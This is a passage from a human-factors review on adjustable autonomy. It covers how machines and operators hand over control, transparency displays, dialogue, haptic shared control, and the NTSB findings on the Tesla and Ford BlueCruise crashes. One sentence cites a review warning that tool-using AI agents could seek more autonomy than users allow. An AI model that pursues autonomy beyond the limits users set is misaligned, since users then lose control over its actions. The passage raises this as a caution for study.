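If h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, asking is worthwhile whenever human control would save more than 0.5. For an attentive operator, with p at 0.7, overriding is worthwhile when the saving exceeds about 0.43, so the machine could rely on the operator to step in. For an inattentive operator, with p at 0.3, the saving has to exceed 1.0. When the saving is between 0.5 and 1.0, the inattentive operator should take over, but doing so is worthwhile only if the machine asks.

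Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated drone descending to a set height. The method's total penalty was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the machine always did. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the drone's error passed a fixed limit did worst, at 55.3.

The method's success proves little, because it minimised the same cost function that the researchers used to judge it, and the "human" was a second control program whose chance of intervening was known in advance. The simple rule's failure is more informative, because the rule resembles the threshold that Chiou and colleagues abandoned. The rule changed control less than once per run on average, compared with 1.8 times for the better method. Too much switching therefore cannot have been its main fault, and it probably switched at the wrong moments.

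### Negotiating who does what

The operator and the machine can negotiate after one of them refuses a change of mode. Panagopoulos and colleagues cite a system in which a human and a robot negotiate over control, each conceding more as time passes. Chiou and colleagues had suggested negotiation after their experiment with the real robot, where an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre needed a way to decline a switch, and the switcher needed a way to insist on one in an emergency.

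Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, tested spoken negotiation between 18 people and a household robot, MICoBot. Each person worked with the robot on one of three jobs, such as packing a gift box or assembling a toy car, and discussed with it who would do each step. This divides the work more finely than choosing between driving modes does.

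To decide whether to ask for help, MICoBot compares the time it would need for a step, including time lost to likely failures, with

(α / p) × T

where T is the time the human would need, α is how much more the human's time is worth than the robot's, and p is the estimated probability that the human will agree. Suppose the robot would need 60 seconds, the human would need 10 and α is 2. If p is 0.5, the human's cost comes to 40, so the robot asks. If p is 0.25, it comes to 80, and the robot tries the step itself. MICoBot estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far, so a few grumpy replies can make it stop asking.

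In one exchange, the robot asked a participant to open a package with scissors. The participant replied that the robot should fetch the scissors and open the package itself. The robot offered to bring the scissors but explained that it could not use them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. The negotiation both corrected the participant's model of the system and settled the division of work.

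Such discussions raised acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55 to 86 percent. Acceptance rose only from 70 to 75 percent with a comparison system that relied on a language model alone. MICoBot completed 78 percent of the jobs, while the comparison system completed 28 percent.

Dialogue explains only part of this gap. MICoBot had learned in simulation which steps it was likely to fail at. The comparison system had not, so it often took on steps it could not do. People also did 40 percent of the steps with MICoBot and 18 percent with the other system. A separate test with simulated humans isolated the effect of who could start a conversation. Performance fell slightly when only the robot could start one, and much more when only the human could, because the robot then could not ask for help.

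Negotiation, like a switcher, can fail when the machine misunderstands what the person is trying to do. One participant wanted to flatten the tissue paper in the gift box and asked the robot to hold the toy car out of the way. The robot responded by asking for help with the lid and then talked about the ribbons. This task was not urgent, but there is much less time to clear up a misunderstanding when a robot is stuck in a doorway during a rescue or a drone is a few metres above a runway.

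### Planning the handovers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe what they learned about software waiting for people when they used it to manage their own meetings. Each member of their research group at the University of Southern California had an assistant program called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

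At first, if the user did not reply to Friday's question, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to choose. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

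In both versions, a handover was a single event. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. They write H when the human has the decision, A when the software agent has it, and D for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide". ADH means that the agent tries to decide, arranges more time if it cannot, and then asks the user.

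The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and what the wait costs everyone else. For H(T)A, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F) [Q_A − W(T)]

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, F is the total probability of a reply before T, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the cost of waiting. The original equation also lets the quality of a decision change over time.

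Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Waiting reduces the value by 1 if the user replies within five minutes and by 3 if not. An agent that keeps waiting always gets an answer eventually, but a late answer brings the total reduction from waiting to 12. Postponing the meeting reduces the value by 1 and gives the user another five minutes, with the same chance of replying and no further reduction.

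| Strategy | 60% chance of a reply in five minutes | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A: decide at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| H: ask and keep waiting | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| H(5)A: ask, then decide | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| H(5)DH(5)A: ask, postpone, ask again, then decide | 6.8 | 1.4 |

It is worth postponing the meeting to ask the user a second time if they are likely to answer, but the agent should decide at once if they are probably giving a lecture. The best plan therefore also depends on the machine's estimate of whether the operator is available to respond.

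Assistants that planned this way worked for the group around the clock for several months. The assistants made thousands of decisions about when to act and when to ask, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible. Users still wanted some decisions kept out of the calculation, so the researchers added constraints that could forbid an action or require the assistant to ask first.

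A similar plan might have suited the robot in the university building. The switcher could have proposed autonomy, waited a few seconds, and taken control only if the operator stayed silent. An operator reading a hazard sign would decline, while one absorbed in the floor plan would probably not answer. A ground robot can also stand still while it waits, whereas a drone on final approach has to abort the landing to gain time.

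Handing over the decision to postpone a meeting is simpler than handing over driving, because the strategy ends once somebody has decided. An operator who loses control of a robot can take it back a second later, so the handover plan also has to cover what happens if the other side objects afterwards.

Researchers are now returning to these strategies for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using them to govern when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. The agent would have to estimate whether an action is reversible as well as whether the user is available. An agent can also predict how its behaviour will affect what people later delegate to it, and the review warns that the agent must not pursue more autonomy instead of respecting the user's limits.

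## Interface design: mode displays, explanations, dialogue and touch

An operator can sensibly accept, refuse or reverse a machine's choice of mode only if the interface shows what the choice involves. Designers have tried to convey this through mode displays, explanations, dialogue and touch. Each adds something different to the shared representation and takes some of the operator's time or attention.

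### Mode displays

Most mode displays show little more than a name, such as HOLD or VNAV ALT. One of the fourteen design heuristics in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) is that displays should convey the current mode, how the system works in it, what the mode is for and what would cause a change to another. For the Boeing 777's autothrottle, a display that follows this heuristic might look like this.

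| What the operator needs | Possible display in HOLD |
|---|---|
| Current mode | HOLD |
| How the system works in it | Thrust levers stay where they are |
| Purpose | Pilot sets the thrust by hand |
| Next change | Speed control returns if both flight directors go off |

The second row contradicts what the pilot flying Asiana 214 believed about HOLD. A line reading "will not descend at the planned point" might have helped the 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, but not those who never looked at it.

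Extra text also competes with everything else on a crowded screen. Jalaeian and colleagues warn in another heuristic that signals can mask one another, so an operator may miss one that is plainly there. They want the current mode always visible and each change clearly announced, but they treat how forcefully to announce it as a separate decision. They rank displays by assertiveness. The mildest only present information. More assertive ones highlight it, make a recommendation, interrupt the operator until they respond, or block all further work, and at the highest level the machine takes over. They advise designers to use the least assertive display they can, because a forceful but misleading interruption can badly damage performance.

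Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from 120 articles and revised them twice, first after eight practitioners had used them to evaluate real designs and again after another thirteen had done so. The researchers say the heuristics still need empirical testing. The list is a careful summary of expert opinion, but nobody has yet shown that a display built from it prevents mode errors.

Written requirements for robots are much less demanding. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers and sorted them by subject. Ten concerned notifying people of mode changes. In a second collection of 448 requirements from other sources, only six did, and none of these came from aerospace, where the problem is best known.

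A count like this does not measure importance, since one binding rule can be enough, and the wording of the requirements is more informative. Mavridou and colleagues give an example from a NASA standard, under which a system "shall notify the human operator of mode changes" in safety-critical operations. A system could meet that requirement by announcing each change as it happened, without showing what would trigger the next one. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not fully cover anticipating shifts in control.

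They found similar gaps around failures and handovers. The second collection had one requirement about recovering from a failure, three about restarting and four about overriding or shutting down the robot. It had none about a decision aid warning that it cannot handle a problem.

Displays become harder to design when one person supervises many vehicles in different modes. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality system in which the operator looks down on a miniature 3D model of the site with the drones flying over it. Each drone can inspect a building by itself, follow a route the operator edits, or fly under manual control. When the operator takes over a drone, the system puts a yellow marker on it in the model and on a flat map, and shows the word "Manual" in the status list and on the control panel. Only one drone can be in manual mode at a time.

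An early version of FleetScape automatically centred, rotated and zoomed in on the drone the operator selected, then followed it. This made taking over faster, but pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the fleet, so the final version zooms more gently. In an exploratory test, six professional pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more drones, they mostly waited for something to go wrong and then reacted, so even a display that shows each drone's mode clearly can give an operator too much to read.

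### Explanations

A mode display shows what the machine is doing, while an explanation shows why. The usual guide to designing explanations is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises its three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are.

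For a drone that proposes to land automatically, level 1 would be the proposal and the chosen runway. Level 2 might add that the crosswind is within limits and that both altimeters agree. Level 3 might add the expected touchdown time and the chance of an aborted landing. The levels mirror Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but here the operator perceives, understands and projects the machine's behaviour.

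Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known test in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

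Performance, trust and ratings of usability rose with the amount of information, but workload and response times did not. This was encouraging, because more information on a screen could easily have slowed people down.

The set-up favoured explanations, though. The participants had facts that the agent had not taken into account, so seeing its reasoning could show them what was missing. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gave people good reason to check it.

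### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation can help people accept correct advice, reject wrong advice, or both. It can also just make the advice more persuasive. Suppose people accept 90 percent of correct recommendations and reject 50 percent of wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 96 percent of the correct ones but reject only 35 percent of the wrong ones. Whether explanations improve their overall accuracy depends on how often the machine is right.

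| Machine is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| 62.5% of the time, as in Mercado's experiment | 75.0% | 73.1% |

With the more reliable machine, accuracy improves slightly, but people follow wrong advice in 13 decisions out of 100 instead of 10. That tradeoff may be acceptable when choosing a search plan, but not when the advice is to stay in an automatic landing mode and each wrong acceptance could cause a crash. Researchers therefore need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

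Tatasciore and colleagues cite several experiments that found this kind of bias. Greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice, but they rejected wrong advice no more often, and in some cases less often.

Their own experiments had participants choose the better of two vehicles for each mission, based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A program called the Recommender advised them and was wrong 20 percent of the time. The detailed display had bar graphs of each vehicle's scores, with a symbol for every factor the program had included, so if it had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing. Sometimes the display revealed an error too small to change the best choice, so participants had to spot errors and judge whether they mattered.

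The detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments on the same task, they found that greater transparency improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and perceived workload. The average benefit therefore seems real but small enough for a single experiment to miss. They also note that transparency does not seem to protect people from the effects of time pressure or other tasks, which are common when an operator has to decide on a mode.

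The content of an explanation also matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that information about the automation's confidence did not have the same benefit as transparency, probably because an operator can compare a stated reason with the map but has little to compare a confidence figure with. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the information about each vehicle from the recommendation. The extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people without one seemed to study the information more closely. The researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation.

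*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that showing the agent's uncertainty seemed to make an interface less usable but improved performance. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise trust any further. The lack of added trust is no reason to leave out uncertainty when the agent really is uncertain.

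### What the wider evidence adds

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched 1,575 papers for controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found 17 that met their criteria. Overall, transparency tended to help. The evidence was most promising for people who were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it, and in those roles the gains in awareness and performance came without extra workload. Results varied with the task, the kind of machine and how closely designers had built the explanations into the displays people already used.

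About half of the experiments were military, and eight used the SAT model. Even studies based on the same model can disagree. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested displays for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers and found no significant difference in workload or in answers to questions about the situation.

Professional operators are a harder test because they already have displays they know well. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload.

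Only one of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review came from the nuclear industry. Skraaning and Jamieson, the critics of the lumberjack effect, have also tested transparency with operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites them for the point that the right design depends on the work. Unlike a squad robot, which has one plan to explain, a control room has many automatic devices acting at once, and explaining all of them could obscure the process display.

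Almost all of this research concerns advice about plans, vehicles or routes. An operator who consents to a machine's proposal to change mode is making a similar decision, so the findings probably apply to that decision too. They apply less well when a machine changes mode without the operator's consent, because the operator then receives the explanation after the decision.

### Dialogue

Explanations go mainly from the machine to the operator, but in a dialogue the operator can answer, and each side can check what the other meant. Saget and colleagues based their proposal for drone operators on grounding, the process by which people in conversation build common ground.

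The interface Saget and colleagues propose would translate an operator's requests into commands for the vehicle. If an operator told two drones to search an area, the interface would identify which drones and which area the operator meant, generate the commands and fill in details such as the path. If it lacked information it needed, such as the first waypoint, it would ask the operator. Saget and colleagues estimate that a spoken command could replace more than twenty manual actions for some kinds of data entry. However, speech is more ambiguous than a button press.

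A component called the interaction manager would decide how to handle the ambiguity. It would have several ways of doing each job, some leaving most of the work to the operator and others leaving most of it to the software. It would also decide whether to pass on a piece of information, and in what form. It would base these choices on the operator's workload, which it would estimate from four states of the mission.

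| State | How the software would recognise it |
|---|---|
| Routine patrol | The operator has sent the drones no commands |
| Patrol with an anomaly | At least one command in the last few minutes |
| Alarm | One alarm in the last few minutes |
| Intrusion | Several alarms in the last few minutes |

The quieter the state, the more clarifying the interface would leave to the operator.

Saget and colleagues suggest that the software could identify the state by matching recent events against the table, or by keeping a running score that adds points for each alarm or command and lets old points fade. Suppose an alarm adds 4 points, a command adds 1, the score halves every two minutes, and a score of 6 or more indicates an intrusion. Two alarms two minutes apart give 2 + 4 = 6, which is enough, but two alarms six minutes apart give only 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Six commands in quick succession also give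 6, even though no alarm has sounded and the table would put the mission in the second state. The score is arguably the better guide to how busy the operator is, and the table to how serious the threat is.

The rule about workload needs an exception for modes. It is worth asking the operator to clarify a request when

(1 − p) × E > a

where p is the probability that the software has understood correctly, E is the cost of acting on a misunderstanding, and a is the cost of interrupting. Suppose that p is 0.95, and that a is 1 in a quiet period and 4 in an emergency. If the request is to change a camera view and a mistake costs 10, the expected loss is 0.5, so the software should never ask. If the request is to put a drone under manual control and a mistake costs 100, the expected loss is 5, so it should ask even in an emergency. Saget and colleagues' principle that understanding must be good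 enough for the current purpose leaves room for such an exception, but their four states measure only how busy the mission is.

Saget and colleagues proposed all of this as an extension to their prototype and reported no test of the interaction manager. Work on the household robot MICoBot later showed that dialogue can help settle who does what, but it did not test whether an interface should ask busy people fewer questions.

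### Touch

Displays, explanations and most dialogue compete for the operator's eyes and ears. Touch can convey some of the same information through the hands or body. Its main advantage for supervisors is that they can feel what the machine is commanding before the result appears on a screen.

Someone who steers by hand knows what command they have just given. A supervisor usually sees only the vehicle's response, which comes later. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, show with a simple model why the command is useful. Suppose that a controller follows a moving target by commanding a speed in proportion to its distance from the target:

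u = K (r − y)

where u is the command, r is the target's position, y is the current position and K is a constant. A supervisor who can observe u and y can work out the target:

r = y + u / K

If K is 4, the cursor is at 2 cm and the command is 4 cm per second, the target must be at 3 cm. Without the command, the supervisor's best guess is the cursor's position, 2 cm. The real controller has a short delay, so the estimate is not perfect, but it reduced the average error from 0.66 to 0.46 in Gilbert and colleagues' simulation.

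They then tested the idea with ten people. A hidden experimenter, playing the automation, used a joystick to chase one of three moving targets and occasionally switched between them. The participant watched the targets and the cursor, and pressed a key to show which target the experimenter was chasing. In one condition, the participant rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the experimenter's. In another, they could see this joystick moving but did not touch it. In the third, it stayed still.

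| Average | No command shown | Joystick seen | Joystick felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the correct target selected | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in noticing a switch (seconds) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the joystick move than when they only saw it, but not significantly more accurate than when they had no information about the command. No other difference in accuracy was significant. Several participants said they ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting when they could only see it. The experimenter also chased the targets less accurately in some conditions than in others, which strongly affected how well participants did. The result suggests that touch conveys this signal better than sight, but it does not yet show that the signal is worth adding.

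An airliner's moving thrust levers work on a similar principle. On the 777, a pilot whose hand is on the levers can feel the autothrottle adjusting the power in SPEED mode. The levers stay still in HOLD, but they may also stay still in SPEED if the power needs no adjustment, so touch is a poor way to convey why the autothrottle isn't acting.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used touch to signal hazards rather than commands. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both. For the drone, vibrations on the back showed the hazard's horizontal direction, and vibrations on the chest or stomach showed whether it was above or below.

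| Average self-rated awareness | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Ratings were significantly higher with the vest, with or without camera views, than with cameras alone, and workload did not differ significantly. Even with blank screens, people wearing the vest felt better informed than people with four camera views. But the simulator gave the vest the hazards' exact locations, while people using only the cameras had to find the hazards themselves. A real vest would be limited by how well the machine's sensors detected hazards.

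The awareness score also adds participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their rating of how demanding it was. An interface can therefore raise the score by making the task feel easier. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but Wang and colleagues analysed their ratings, not the accuracy of those reports. The vest did not convey the vehicle's mode or planned actions, so a supervisor wearing it could know where a hazard was without knowing whether the vehicle was about to avoid it.

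### Interdependence instead of levels

All four kinds of interface can show an operator which mode is active. Some researchers argue that designers should not begin by choosing a level of autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams. Their main objection is that a level describes how the work is divided but leaves out too much about how the people and machines depend on each other while doing it.

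Their alternative, which they developed further in *Coactive Design* (2014), starts from those dependencies. The designer splits a task into parts and asks how well each team member could do each part and how the others could help. The answers determine what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct. For a drone like Watchkeeper, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Part of the landing | Computer | Crew | What the interface needs |
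|---|---|---|---|
| Following the glide path | Reliable | Cannot do it | Position and speed, so the crew can monitor |
| Detecting touchdown | Usually right | Could confirm it from a camera | The computer's judgement, the camera view and a way to reject the judgement |
| Weighing the danger of a second attempt | Knows only the drone's own limits | Can judge the risk to people nearby | A way to tell the computer to land or abort |

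A single level of automation would describe this landing as highly automatic, but it would not show that the crew could help with touchdown or that they would need a camera view and a control to do so. Selecting Master Override barely changes the level, even though only the crew can then abort.

The method is hard to apply because designers have to predict how each member might fail and how another could help. The Watchkeeper table is easy to fill in after two accidents, but before them a designer might have rated touchdown detection as fully reliable and left the crew with nothing to check.

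### Control that both sides share continuously

David Abbink and Frank Flemisch question a different feature of levels of automation, the assumption that control has to move in steps. Abbink and colleagues study haptic shared control, in which a person and a machine both apply force to the same steering wheel or stick. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and either follow it or push against it. Flemisch compares this kind of cooperation to riding a horse. A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct every step, loosen them and let the horse find the way, or do something in between.

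In a simplified version that ignores the forces from the road, the wheel settles at

θ = θₘ + T / k

where θₘ is the angle the machine is steering towards, T is the force with which the driver turns the wheel away from it, and k is the stiffness of the machine's guidance. If T is 3 newton-metres and k is 0.5 newton-metres per degree, the driver can turn the wheel 6 degrees away from the machine's choice. If k is 0.1, the same effort turns it 30 degrees. With k near zero the driver is steering by hand, and with a very large k the machine is in charge. Manual and automatic become the two ends of a continuous range.

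Haptic shared control differs from the touch display in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment. They explain that a supervisor who feels a machine's command must take over to change it, whereas a driver under haptic shared control can change it by pushing on the wheel. The driver and the machine can therefore settle a small disagreement about steering without a mode change and the confusion it may cause.

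Continuous control still leaves the problem of choosing a mode. Someone has to set k, and the driver has to know roughly what it is. If the machine stiffens the wheel by itself, it has in effect changed the mode without a command. A wheel that offers no resistance can mean that the driver's steering matches the machine's guidance or that the guidance has switched off. Many decisions also have no middle setting, such as whether to abort a drone's landing or veto a missile launch.

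Mica Endsley has defended levels of automation against such critics. She considers the choice of level one of the central decisions in designing an automated system because it affects the operator's workload, awareness and ability to recover from failures. Her experiment with Kaber would have been hard to run without names for the arrangements it compared. She does not claim that choosing a level completes the design, since the interface still has to support the operator at that level.

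The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Levels of automation let researchers compare arrangements, but they are poor predictors of behaviour when the interface also changes, as Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment showed. If the designers had analysed interdependence, they would have asked why operators in that experiment needed predictions of busy periods, and might have marked the more distant predictions as less reliable.

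## Evidence from driver assistance and remotely supervised ships

Pilots train on each type of airliner they fly, but drivers can buy a car with several automation modes and use it on a motorway without training on them. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, cite studies in which drivers learned about these modes mainly by trial and error.

Carmakers and regulators describe the modes with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in what the driver has to do, and they can look the same from the driver's seat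 because the car steers and keeps its distance in both.

Drivers can also take over one function and leave the rest to the car. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a driver who accelerates past 80 mph in the hands-free mode switches the system to the hands-required mode, and the car keeps steering. In the Volvo that Kim and colleagues used, holding down the accelerator switched Level 2 off altogether. A habit that is safe in one car can therefore cause a mode error in another. Mohammad et al. add that the growing variety of functions makes it hard for drivers to know even which ones their own cars have.

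### Mode awareness on the road

Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to drive for about 45 minutes on a city highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, but in Level 3 a person hidden in the back seat was driving. Each participant had a short introduction to the modes, like one a car dealer might give, and a display behind the wheel showed which mode was active.

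| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a request to take over | 3 | 3 |

Not all of this behavior was mode confusion. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is harmless and may be habit or caution, though one driver who did so was "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems". Taking them off in Level 2 is more dangerous. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which suggests the driver was testing what the car could do. In the other nine, the driver may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3 or not understood the instructions.

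Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. The article gives the number of drivers who did this as four in the text but 15 in a table.

Two of the three drivers who were unsure of the mode after taking over had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it switched to manual driving. In Degani and Heymann's terms, this mismatch is an error state, and a driver who makes this mistake might wait for the car to brake. The confusion arose only at the first request to take over, so drivers may learn the rule quickly, but a new owner's first request could come in heavy traffic. Changing the rule might just confuse different drivers, since Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers preferred to go from Level 3 to manual.

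Offering both partial and conditional automation (Levels 2 and 3) in one car seems to cause some mode errors. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldhütter and others in which people made more of these errors when they alternated between the two levels than when they had only partial automation.

A better display alone may not prevent errors. The drivers in Gothenburg used two displays and made errors with both. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, concluded that drivers' preconceptions about the automation were a major cause of misuse, whichever interface they used. Such preconceptions vary by brand. In a survey cited by the NTSB, the share of Level 2 car owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers.

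Studies of production cars have found similar problems. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies of the Tesla Model S. Mica Endsley kept a record of driving one for six months, and mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The lever for the automation sat just below the turn signal, so the car sometimes sped up when Endsley meant to change lanes. Banks and colleagues found that mode confusion was common even among alert drivers who wanted to remain in control. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers believed that Level 2 was on when the car was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving manually. They often learned of their mistake from the researchers or the car's behaviour rather than from the display. One man noticed he was having to steer and only then saw that the blue automation symbol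 was missing.

None of the confusion in these three studies led to a hazard. van der Ploeg and colleagues also warn that mode confusion is hard to isolate, because a late reaction may equally come from distraction or a high workload. They distinguish three causes:

- misperceiving what the car is doing, such as thinking that cruise control has slowed it when a hill has
- not knowing how the system works, such as believing that automatic braking detects every kind of obstacle
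- misjudging what the system's limits mean for safety, such as looking away because the car is steering well

A clearer display helps mainly with the first.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight.

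The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2. Data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent.

News reports were less consistent. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he told them he had passed out while using Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system. Pressing the accelerator can leave a car steering itself, as with BlueCruise, or switch the automation off, as in the Gothenburg Volvo. The NTSB's preliminary report does not establish which happened in Katy. It also gives no probable cause, although The Next Web's summary presents the driver as the cause.

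Investigators have therefore established that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not what he believed. He may have wanted to go faster and expected the car to handle the turn, which would be mode confusion about a partial override. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If he had passed out, he had no belief about the mode. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These suggest he was impatient with the software at some point, but they don't show what he was thinking as he approached the junction.

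The override follows the common rule that the human's input takes priority. This helps when a driver has seen a danger that the software has not detected. But the rule also applies when the driver's foot slips, and a car that measures only how far the pedal has moved cannot distinguish a slip from a deliberate press.

### Two Ford crashes

The NTSB's report on BlueCruise covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

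| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Motorways that Ford has approved | Any road with suitable markings, width and curves |
| How the car checks the driver | Camera that tracks gaze | Camera, plus force on the steering wheel |
| Maximum cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode, but it does not show this change. Ford chose the 65 mph limit because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, remained on in both cars, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react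 in these conditions.

The San Antonio driver seems to have understood the modes he could see. Earlier in the trip, the car twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and alerted him, and both times he put force on the wheel within two seconds. The problem was that he paid too little attention to the road. He was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen, and in the last five seconds he looked at it three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively.

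The car nevertheless classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, so in Saget and colleagues' terms it had a faulty model of the operator. Its monitoring system alerted a driver who looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96 percent of the time looking away without an alert. At the San Antonio car's speed, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

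In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. A still image showed a rectangular object in her hand, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone at the top of the wheel, and the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so the automation was only part of the explanation.

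The NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction to overreliance on automation. This is an inference, unlike the glances, which were recorded. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and his lawyer declined the NTSB's interview requests on his behalf. People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. But several studies that the NTSB cites support the inference, because they found that drivers did more unrelated things in Level 2 than in manual driving.

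The NTSB also says that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with the unmentioned 65 mph limit. Both drivers may have known BlueCruise well from everyday use without learning that it would not slow for a stopped car at that speed.

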